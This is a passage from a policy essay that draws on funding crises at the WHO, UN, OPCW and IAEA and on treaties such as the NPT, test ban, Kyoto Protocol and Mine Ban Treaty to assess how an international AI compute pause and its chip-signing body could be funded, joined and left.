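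It is too early to judge how well the WHO will continue to do its work. It can still produce treaties, since its members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations. Losing a quarter of its staff will do more harm to work that needs people in the field, such as tracking outbreaks, and that harm might not be visible until there is a large outbreak.

Few countries followed the United States out. Argentina announced its departure from the WHO about two weeks after Trump's order.

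### Dozens of exits at once

In January 2026 the White House published a list of 66 international bodies that the United States would leave and stop funding. The list came from a review of nearly 200 organisations, which Schaefer says had missed its August 2025 deadline. The ILO and many other large organisations were not on the list and did not know whether the United States would remain a member or pay. Schaefer, who considers the ILO useful but not vital, argues that this indecision has reduced American influence.

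The United States kept funding some international bodies. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) found that funding for the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, which fights a parasitic fish, continued at about its usual level in fiscal year 2025, while many other organisations fared worse. The administration also pledged $2 billion for the UN's humanitarian work in 2026. Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* explains that this did little for the UN's basic finances, and Secretary-General António Guterres still warned of "imminent financial collapse". Governments can choose what their voluntary contributions fund, and they will seldom choose to pay the salaries of people who might rule against them.

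The UN is shrinking even though no member has left. At the end of April 2026, members owed its regular budget $2.8 billion, including $2.04 billion owed by the United States and $429 million by China, according to a presentation reported by the United Nations. Guterres had already proposed a 2026 regular budget 15.1 percent smaller than the 2025 one, with fewer staff, as Mishra (2025) reported in *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*. On 30 June the General Assembly amended a longstanding rule to ease the cash shortage, but Human Rights Watch (2026) says severe funding problems remain.

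Part of the American debt would build up under any president, because a 1994 law caps the American contribution at 25 percent of the UN peacekeeping budget, while the UN's formula currently sets the American share at about 26 percent. By 2026 the United States owed more than $2.3 billion for peacekeeping, but the one-point gap can explain only a small part of that.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute criticizes China for withholding contributions, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, China had paid its 2026 dues to the regular budget in full by September. A body that relied on China should therefore expect to get its money late in the year, while one that relied on the United States might not get it at all.

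### Weapons inspectors without money

Chemical and nuclear weapons inspectorates are the closest existing counterparts to a body that would check on AI chips. Stricker (October 2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the United States was limiting money for two leading non-proliferation agencies, even though the State Department had said both directly advanced American security.

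The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. On 23 November its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million ($91 million) annual budget, mostly because of US arrears (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). She ordered every part of the secretariat to suspend operational activities from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026).

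Accounts differ on how much the United States owed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian summary of a Washington Post article, says that the United States had paid only a fifth of the roughly $90 million it owed for the year. But $90 million is about the OPCW's whole budget. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a letter from 19 experts that gives the unpaid amount as $17 million, which is more plausible. If the American share is a little over a fifth of the budget, or about $20 million, and the United States had paid a fifth of that, it would still owe about $16 million. All members together owed about €20 million ($22 million), so the United States probably accounted for about three-quarters of the shortfall.

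Erath thinks the OPCW lost American support because of a general scepticism about international organisations. The OPCW had done nothing in particular to lose that support, and Erath points out that both American parties have traditionally backed it. The State Department told the Washington Post that it supported the OPCW's mission but was continually assessing whether the organisation spent American money responsibly.

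This came at a bad time for the OPCW's work. In May, its experts in Syria had confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical weapons left from Bashar al-Assad's rule, and in August they began supervising the weapons' destruction. By late September, Syria had destroyed just over half of them, and teams were still searching for more. The OPCW's financial advisers had warned in July that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections, which they called unprecedented.

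Syria also shows that full funding does not guarantee success. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, writes that the OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, and that Assad continued to use chemical weapons afterwards. Inspectors had verified only what Syria declared, and a coalition that counted a country's registered AI chips could likewise miss unregistered ones.

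The sum is small. Companies spend $17 million on AI infrastructure about every nine minutes. Dozens of OPCW members could easily have covered the debt, but the gap remained on 23 November. They may have feared that paying another country's dues would encourage more countries to stop paying. A pause coalition should not assume that its members would rescue a signing body just because they could easily afford to.

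The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not secretly making nuclear weapons, was short of money in June 2026, when its head, Rafael Grossi, said it could pay for its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not paid their dues for the year, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the budget, roughly $250 million, and both have increasingly paid late, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*.

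World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* describes an earlier funding crisis at the IAEA, in September 2023, when members owed more than €200 million and Grossi said he might be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on. He could find only one similar case, in 1995. By November 2025, about two years later, the agency was short of cash again, although every EU country had paid in full, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025).

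A member more than two years in arrears loses its vote, which is the only penalty for not paying. APLN thinks this penalty has been enough to prevent long defaults. But a country can pay a year late and keep its vote while the agency postpones work. APLN calls the delays bullying and warns that they could give the large contributors undue influence over the agency's programme.

The agency's staff have proposed raising its cash reserve to a twelfth of its regular budget, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* supports the proposal. The reserve would then cover one month with no income, or a little over two months if only the American and Chinese dues were missing. That would help with ordinary late payments but would not get the agency through a deliberate cutoff.

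The IAEA's most important inspections also stopped for reasons other than money. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the damaged sites, and in February 2026 the agency stopped all its field work in Iran because of the war. It resumed only with a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant around the start of June. That month, the head of the IAEA (2026) told its board that the agency had lost track of nuclear material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency could not do its main job in Iran even though it had about 800 inspectors and a legal mandate.

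### How often states leave and organisations die

These cases could be unrepresentative, since they mostly involve large UN bodies and one unusually rich member. Political scientists have looked at the whole population. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019), in *Hello, Goodbye*, collected data on 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year across the entire world. By that standard, the 66 bodies on the American list of January 2026 equal about a third of everything that all countries did in seven decades. (The comparison is loose, because many entries on the list are UN offices and other bodies that are not organisations with members in the usual sense.)

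They also found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, when they had lost influence, and when other states had left before them. Nationalist governments were not the main explanation. In a body that voted to switch off its data centers, the United States would probably have both lost influence and moved away from the other members' preferences.

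The last finding means that exits can spread, though the American cases suggest they don't usually spread far. Britain and Singapore followed the United States out of UNESCO in the 1980s, Israel left with it in 2018, and Argentina followed it out of the WHO. These governments were friendly to Washington or shared its complaint. Such exits would threaten a pause coalition more than they did UNESCO, because several of the governments most likely to follow Washington host chip factories.

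International organisations close more often than the history of the UN suggests. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental bodies created between 1815 and 2015 had ceased to exist. In *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), she found that outside shocks, such as wars, were a leading immediate cause. New organisations, those with few members and those without a central structure were the most likely to close.

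Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra (2021) ran a similar analysis of 150 organisations in *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order*. Only the size of the secretariat, the body's permanent staff, clearly predicted survival. Flexible treaty terms, which negotiators include so that an organisation can adapt to shocks, made no measurable difference. A large staff might keep an organisation alive by finding new donors and new tasks. But it might also only reflect how much members already valued the organisation, so hiring more people would not necessarily protect a signing body.

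An international organisation can survive without achieving much. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classed about 52 percent of the international economic organisations it examined as alive, 10 percent as dead and 38 percent as zombies, which still meet but make little progress on their founding goals. Organisations with more independence and better staff were more likely to be alive. Studies that count only deaths would include the zombies among the survivors.

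### What would be different for a chip-authorizing body

A new signing body with a few dozen staff would look fragile by these measures because it would be young and small, and in a partial coalition it might also have few members. Placing it inside an older organisation would help with the first two problems. But if that organisation were the IAEA, the signing body would depend on members that pay late. And if all three of Buterin's signatories depended on American dues, a single US decision could leave them all short of money at once.

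The body would be cheap to run because it would be small. Signing one message a week costs very little, and most of the budget would go on security, legal work and people who can judge when to refuse to sign. Even if it cost as much as the OPCW, it would need only about $91 million a year. A levy of one cent on every $100 spent on AI infrastructure would cover that, raising around $100 million.

The World Intellectual Property Organization is a precedent for funding an international body this way. It gets most of its income from the fees that companies pay to file patents and trademarks, so it depends much less on governments' dues than the UN does. If chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea collected the levy on each AI chip they sold, neither Congress nor the White House could defund the body by failing to approve a payment, though Washington could still object to the levy or retaliate against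 it.

The levy would raise little money during a pause, when the body was most important, because companies would buy few chips. The signatories would therefore need a reserve that could last longer than the pause. If the body cost as much to run as the OPCW, two years would cost about $180 million, which the levy could raise in less than two years. By comparison, the IAEA is asking for a reserve that covers one month.

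Inspections would cost much more than signatures, because inspectors would have to find unlocked chips, visit data centers and check that exempt hardware is doing what its owner claims. According to APLN, the IAEA has about 800 inspectors and spends roughly half a billion dollars a year on all its work. A coalition could fund inspections and signatures separately, so that a shortage of money for inspections did not also stop the signatures.

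When the OPCW runs out of money, inspections stop and the countries under inspection have more freedom. Under Buterin's rule, a signing body that ran out of money would stop issuing signatures, and every locked chip would halt. This would be an advantage during a pause, because a member could not restart its chips by withholding funds.

In normal times the same feature would discourage any country with many locked chips from withholding payment. The United States can underpay the OPCW without any noticeable immediate loss, whereas a missed signature would shut down hospitals and banks in the United States as well as elsewhere. But a country with mostly unlocked chips would have the opposite incentive, since it could hurt its rivals by letting the body fail. The danger would be greatest in the early years, when the United States would still have many unlocked chips.

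After one accidental shutdown, members would probably want chips that kept running when a signature failed to arrive. Those chips would no longer enforce a pause, because a state could end it by disabling the signatory. A grace period of a few weeks would be a safer compromise, with enough time to replace lost staff or appoint a substitute signatory, but each week of grace would also delay the start of a real pause.

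A small staff would also be easier to intimidate. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, which cut them off from American banks and companies. The court, which has about 900 employees, kept working. A signing body might have ten people who could authorize a refusal, and pressure on three or four of them could decide the outcome. Splitting each body's key among officials in several countries, so that no small group could sign alone, would give some protection.

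None of these financial arrangements would replace lost coverage. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a WHO without it can still serve the other 96 percent. When the United States left the ILO in 1977, the organization lost a quarter of its money but only about a twentieth of the world's workers. By contrast, an AI pause body without the United States would lose perhaps a fifth of its dues, which the other members or a levy could replace, and 72 percent of the compute it was meant to control.

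Without China, the body would lose a similar share of its dues but only about 10 percent of the compute, so it could remain useful for longer. It could also stay solvent and fully staffed while China's share of compute, which the pause would not cover, grew. UNESCO and the ILO could wait years for an absent member because their work was nearly as useful without it. A body running a pause of one or two years would not have time to wait, since even the ILO was without the United States for 27 months, longer than the whole pause.

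## Treaties that went ahead without a great power, or lost one

Arms-control and environmental treaties are a closer comparison for a compute pause than the ILO or UNESCO, because members of a pause would also promise to stop doing something dangerous while outsiders remained free to continue. Governments have started several such treaties without the United States, China, Russia or France, and members have mostly kept their promises. Whether the absent power changed its behaviour depended largely on how badly it wanted what the others had given up.

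### Non-proliferation without France and China

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, allowed the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them. Every other member promised not to acquire any. Two of the five, France and China, did not join until 1992.

France and China would have kept their weapons even as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty mainly lacked their promise not to help other countries get the bomb. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined. But in the 1970s it agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium, and sold Iraq a research reactor. American pressure ended the South Korean deal in 1976 and the Pakistani one in 1978, and Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981. France meanwhile helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on export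 rules, 17 years before it joined the treaty.

China, which denounced the treaty as discriminatory, did more damage. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan wrote, in accounts that the Washington Post published in 2009, that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs in the early 1980s. China has denied helping Pakistan build weapons. Khan's network later sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, so help from one country outside the treaty eventually reached three members that had promised to stay non-nuclear.

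In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's share of the credit is disputed, because countries with no interest in a bomb were the readiest to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Sceptics point to American alliances instead. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes when the United States threatened to withdraw its support.

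These explanations are compatible, since the treaty gave Washington a standard to hold its allies to. But they also show that the NPT could work without France and China because the United States and the Soviet Union had both joined and wanted it to succeed. A pause coalition without the United States would lack the country that did most to enforce the NPT.

### A test ban that never took effect

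The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has an unusually strict participation clause. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Even so, nuclear testing almost stopped. Governments had carried out more than 2,000 tests by 1996. After that, India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

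The treaty was only part of the reason the major nuclear powers stopped testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature. The United States had by then tested more than 1,000 times and could rely increasingly on computer simulations, so it gave up fairly little by stopping. France and China are better evidence that the treaty mattered. Each finished its last series of tests in 1996, while diplomats were still negotiating. China accepted the ban even though it had tested only 45 times and had far less data than its rivals.

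Restraint that depends on habit is also easier to abandon. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. American officials have accused Russia and China of secretly conducting very small explosions. Inspectors cannot check these accusations on site, because countries can demand inspections only once the treaty takes effect.

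If a pause agreement required both the United States and China to ratify it, either could keep it from taking effect, as holdouts can with the test ban. The test ban could survive this because most of the nuclear powers had already stopped testing. AI developers have not paused, so the agreement would restrain nobody until the last required country ratified it.

A pause coalition could usefully copy the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Signatories have paid for a worldwide network of about 300 stations for decades without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. Governments that wanted a pause could likewise begin counting chips and testing locks before the United States or China agreed to anything.

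### Kyoto without the United States

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted caps on their greenhouse gas emissions. China joined, but as a developing country it had no cap. The United States, then the world's largest emitter, stayed out after President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

The Kyoto Protocol's participation clause nearly kept it from taking effect. At least 55 countries had to ratify, and the industrialised ones among them had to account for at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36 percent of those emissions and Russia about 17 percent. Without the United States, 64 percent remained, but losing Russia as well would have left 47 percent, so the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified. It did so in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed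 to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

A threshold based on compute could have the same effect. Suppose a pause agreement started once its members held a quarter of the world's compute. It could start without the United States, because the rest of the world has 28 percent. But China has 10 of those 28 percentage points, so if the United States stayed out, the agreement couldn't start without China, and China could demand concessions for joining.

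The protocol's effects are unusually well measured. Aichele and Felbermayr point out in *The Effect of the Kyoto Protocol on Carbon Emissions* that a country that missed its target might still have emitted more without the protocol. Comparing countries with and without caps is also misleading if, say, heavy industry was already shrinking in the capped countries. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for a government's general willingness to join treaties. Joining the court should not affect a country's emissions, so any link between membership and emissions ought to be due to Kyoto.

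On this method, Aichele and Felbermayr found that the protocol cut emissions inside the committed countries by 7 percent. It did not reduce their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country's residents consume, wherever it was made. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by 17 percentage points. In a separate analysis of trade between pairs of countries, they found that committed countries imported about 8 percent more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without commitments, an effect economists call leakage.

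The court might be an imperfect stand-in, since its members are disproportionately European and may have changed in other ways at the same time. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 also drew factories there, though from countries both with and without caps. But American import records show a similar pattern. *Climate Change Policy and Patterns of International Trade* (Wang 2019) found that countries with caps exported less to the United States in high-emission industries, and that this began only as the protocol took effect.

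So the members' own cuts were real, but the climate gained little from them. There is no comparable sign that Kyoto restrained the United States. American emissions fell by about a tenth between 2005 and 2012, but mainly because of the recession and because power companies replaced coal with cheap gas.

For a pause, the equivalent of a country's carbon footprint would be the AI its residents use. If a country switched off its own chips but its companies bought the same services from American data centers, the computing would move abroad and the companies would help pay for the next American model. This is a practical reason for the import restrictions in the middle-power plan.

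### The landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outlaws the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. By late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign behind the ban.

The treaty is also the best case for the view that a norm can influence a great power that refuses to sign. Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the treaty created a new social standard, which changed members' behaviour without a leading state to enforce it and put pressure on outsiders. The American record fits this quite well. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States made no new mines, used them only in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and became the largest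 donor to mine clearance. It did not supply banned mines to anyone until 2024, when the Biden administration sent some to Ukraine.

The timing fits Bower's argument poorly, however, because the United States had suspended exports of these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. The same public campaign may have produced both the suspension and the treaty, in which case the treaty was partly a result of the norm. American restraint was also easy to reverse. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on American mine use and ordered a new policy that would leave much of the decision to commanders.

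Other non-members have behaved very differently from one another. China is still on Landmine Monitor's list of 12 non-members that make mines or reserve the right to, but it has no known active production. India, Myanmar, South Korea and Russia appear to be making or developing mines, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Stigma seems to have restrained only countries that had little use for mines, not those that were fighting.

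Landmine casualties worldwide rose from 6,279 in 2024 to 6,929 in 2025, a five-year high. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a member of the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total, with 1,891 and 1,602 casualties respectively (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). Myanmar's figure fell slightly from the year before, while Syria's rose by nearly 600 as refugees returned to mined land after the war. Syria's increase accounts for most of the global rise and was unrelated to any recent change in the treaty's membership.

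Russia's invasion eventually led some members to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025. The Baltic exits took effect that December, and Poland's, the last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lebanon joined, so total membership fell by four, from 166 countries to 162. The treaty had lost only 3 percent of its members, but these included every NATO country that shares a land border with Russia except Norway.

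A country can fully reverse its disarmament, as Finland plans to do. Finland finished destroying a stockpile of one million mines in August 2015, according to Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025). It now plans to acquire a million new ones, which Overton (2026) criticizes as a danger to civilians in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*. Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines.

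Finland joined the landmine ban in 2012 and for about a decade saw few drawbacks. Then the threat grew from Russia, which had never joined, and Finland's government decided it could no longer safely keep to the ban. A pause coalition without China should expect Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to make the same decision about the pause if Chinese AI began to look militarily decisive.

### What China has refused

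A country can join a treaty and still reject a ruling under it. China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the convention over the South China Sea, and China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal found that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis. China called the decision null and void.

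The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank, judged in 2019 that China was complying with only two of eleven parts of the ruling. Even apparent compliance is hard to credit to the ruling. In October 2016 Chinese ships began letting Filipino fishermen back to Scarborough Shoal, as the tribunal had required. But the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had just visited Beijing and set the ruling aside, so China may have been rewarding him rather than obeying the tribunal. China has since blocked Filipino boats there again.

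The United States reacted in much the same way in 1986, when the International Court of Justice ruled against its support for rebels in Nicaragua. An AI inspectorate that accused either country of hiding a data center should expect a similar reaction, even if that country had signed the treaty.

China has also refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal. When the first Trump administration invited it to three-way talks with Russia in 2020, China replied that it would gladly join once the United States had cut its arsenal to China's level. The Pentagon estimated China's arsenal at a little over 200 warheads at the time and about 600 by 2024. Chinese and American officials met to discuss arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

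China's defenders say that a country with far fewer weapons has no duty to lock in its disadvantage, and its critics say that it is using the time to catch up. Both can be true. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads, about six times as many as China, and about seven times as much compute as China. If China treats chips as it does warheads, it will avoid numerical limits until the compute gap is much smaller.

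China signed the nuclear test ban and stopped testing while it was far behind, so inequality alone does not explain its refusals. The treaty banned explosions for every country and set no permanent ratio between arsenals. China could also still build more warheads from designs it had already tested. A ban on training runs above a certain size would resemble the test ban more than a percentage cut in compute would.

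### How great powers and others have left

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each side gave up a possible advantage so that the other would not have to build more missiles to overcome it. Either could leave with six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. President Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing threats from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

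Russia abandoned a separate treaty on multiple-warhead missiles the next day, but it had signed a new agreement on warhead cuts with Bush a few weeks earlier. Critics of the withdrawal note that Vladimir Putin presented a set of new Russian nuclear weapons in 2018 as a response to it. Defenders note that both countries had far fewer deployed warheads by then. The United States did not place its first interceptor in an Alaskan silo until July 2004, two years after withdrawing, so Russia had plenty of time to decide how to respond.

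North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was much less orderly. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect. In January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it had to wait only the one remaining day. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, and North Korea tested a bomb in October of that year. A longer notice period would hardly have helped, because other governments had almost four years between the announcement and the test and lacked an acceptable way to stop it.

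The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. Members could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year to leave. So although President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. President Biden rejoined 107 days later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and that exit took effect a year later. In January 2026, the United States also listed 66 bodies it would leave, including the 1992 convention under which the Paris Agreement was made. The Senate approved that convention, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin it without another Senate vote.

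No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, but many members have done less than they promised. By September 2025, only 57 of 194 had submitted the new climate plans that were due in February (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The long notice period delayed the first American exit by more than three years, but it did not change American policy, because the Trump administration stopped carrying out the agreement as soon as it had decided to leave.

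### How much notice an AI agreement would need

Finke surveyed the exit terms of treaties on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties contains criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms deal mainly with members that want to leave early. The table adds the Mine Ban Treaty and two proposals for AI.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used the exit |
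|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | United States |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Six months | Five European countries |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Nobody |
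| Paris Agreement | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 12 months | – |
| Finke's proposal | Four months | – |

(Finke gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty's own text says three.)

Finke considers an agreement among the NATO countries and China that limits the compute used to train any one model. Members cannot switch off each other's chips. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, then obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. Members should be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center was 12 months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four, so Finke recommends requiring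 four months' notice to withdraw. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

By this reasoning, the notice period should be no longer than a rival needs to build, because a member that had to wait longer could fall behind while still bound. The limit therefore depends on the rival. The first AI building at Huawei's Horinger site took about 20 months. If China were the outsider and built at that speed, members could accept a year's notice and still respond in time.

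The remaining members, by contrast, want as much warning as possible when a country leaves, and construction times are a poor guide to how much they would get. If the United States withdrew, its data centers would already be built, and any unlocked chips in them could restart on the day its obligations ended. It could spend the notice period assembling staff and planning training runs. Four months would probably be too short for the others to agree on sanctions, let alone for sanctions to work. MIRI's 12 months is better for them, but a government that believed it was in a race would be more tempted to ignore the longer period.

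Finke would allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances, and would omit the exit clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI. The proposal cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and number of warships from 1922. That treaty had an exit clause, but no member could leave under it before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, close to the deadline for leaving on that date. The precedent therefore supports a fixed term with no early exit, followed by a right to leave.

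A fixed term suits a compute pause better than it suits most treaties, because Buterin's pause would last only one or two years. If members could withdraw on 12 months' notice, one that gave notice on the first day of a two-year pause would be free for the second year. A government might also accept being bound for two years more readily than for twenty.

Even without the clause, a state could sometimes leave legally, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal in some cases after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. Governments have also suspended treaties that do not provide for suspension. Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and Ukraine suspended the Mine Ban Treaty in July 2025, although that treaty also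 bars withdrawal during a war. The other members of the mine ban rejected Ukraine's decision but could not reverse it.

Finke proposes an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the limit to lapse would spend the time preparing to race. Finke's plan at least gives members something to negotiate before that date, which Buterin's pause, as he described it, does not.

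### Where a compute pause fits

The landmine ban benefits each country that carries it out, even if others don't. When Mozambique clears its minefields, people there are safer whatever Russia does. Such a treaty can do a great deal of good even if countries with half the world's military power stay out for decades.

Smallpox eradication, by contrast, had to reach every country, because a single surviving outbreak could have restarted the disease. It succeeded partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it. The NPT is closer to the smallpox case, because each new nuclear state adds to the danger for everyone, although the world has lived with several failures.

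A compute pause falls between the landmine ban, under which each cleared minefield reduces danger even if some countries stay out, and smallpox eradication, which needs every country. A pause could work without a few small states, but a great power able to build superintelligence could defeat its purpose by itself. Switching off chips in the member countries would still reduce some dangers, such as accidents and misuse by companies there.

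A norm against dangerous AI development might influence a great power that stayed out of the regime, as the mine ban seems to have influenced the United States. But the United States could do without mines because it had other weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would give up much more by pausing, and Finland left the mine ban for a far smaller military gain. Norms also spread slowly. France and China joined the NPT 22 years after it came into force, and the three largest military powers have stayed out of the mine ban for 29 years.

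A norm would therefore have to be in place before a pause began. Governments could start with an act that nearly everyone already fears and that monitors could detect, as they did with nuclear explosions. A very large training run is a reasonable candidate as long as such runs still need large sites that use a lot of electricity.
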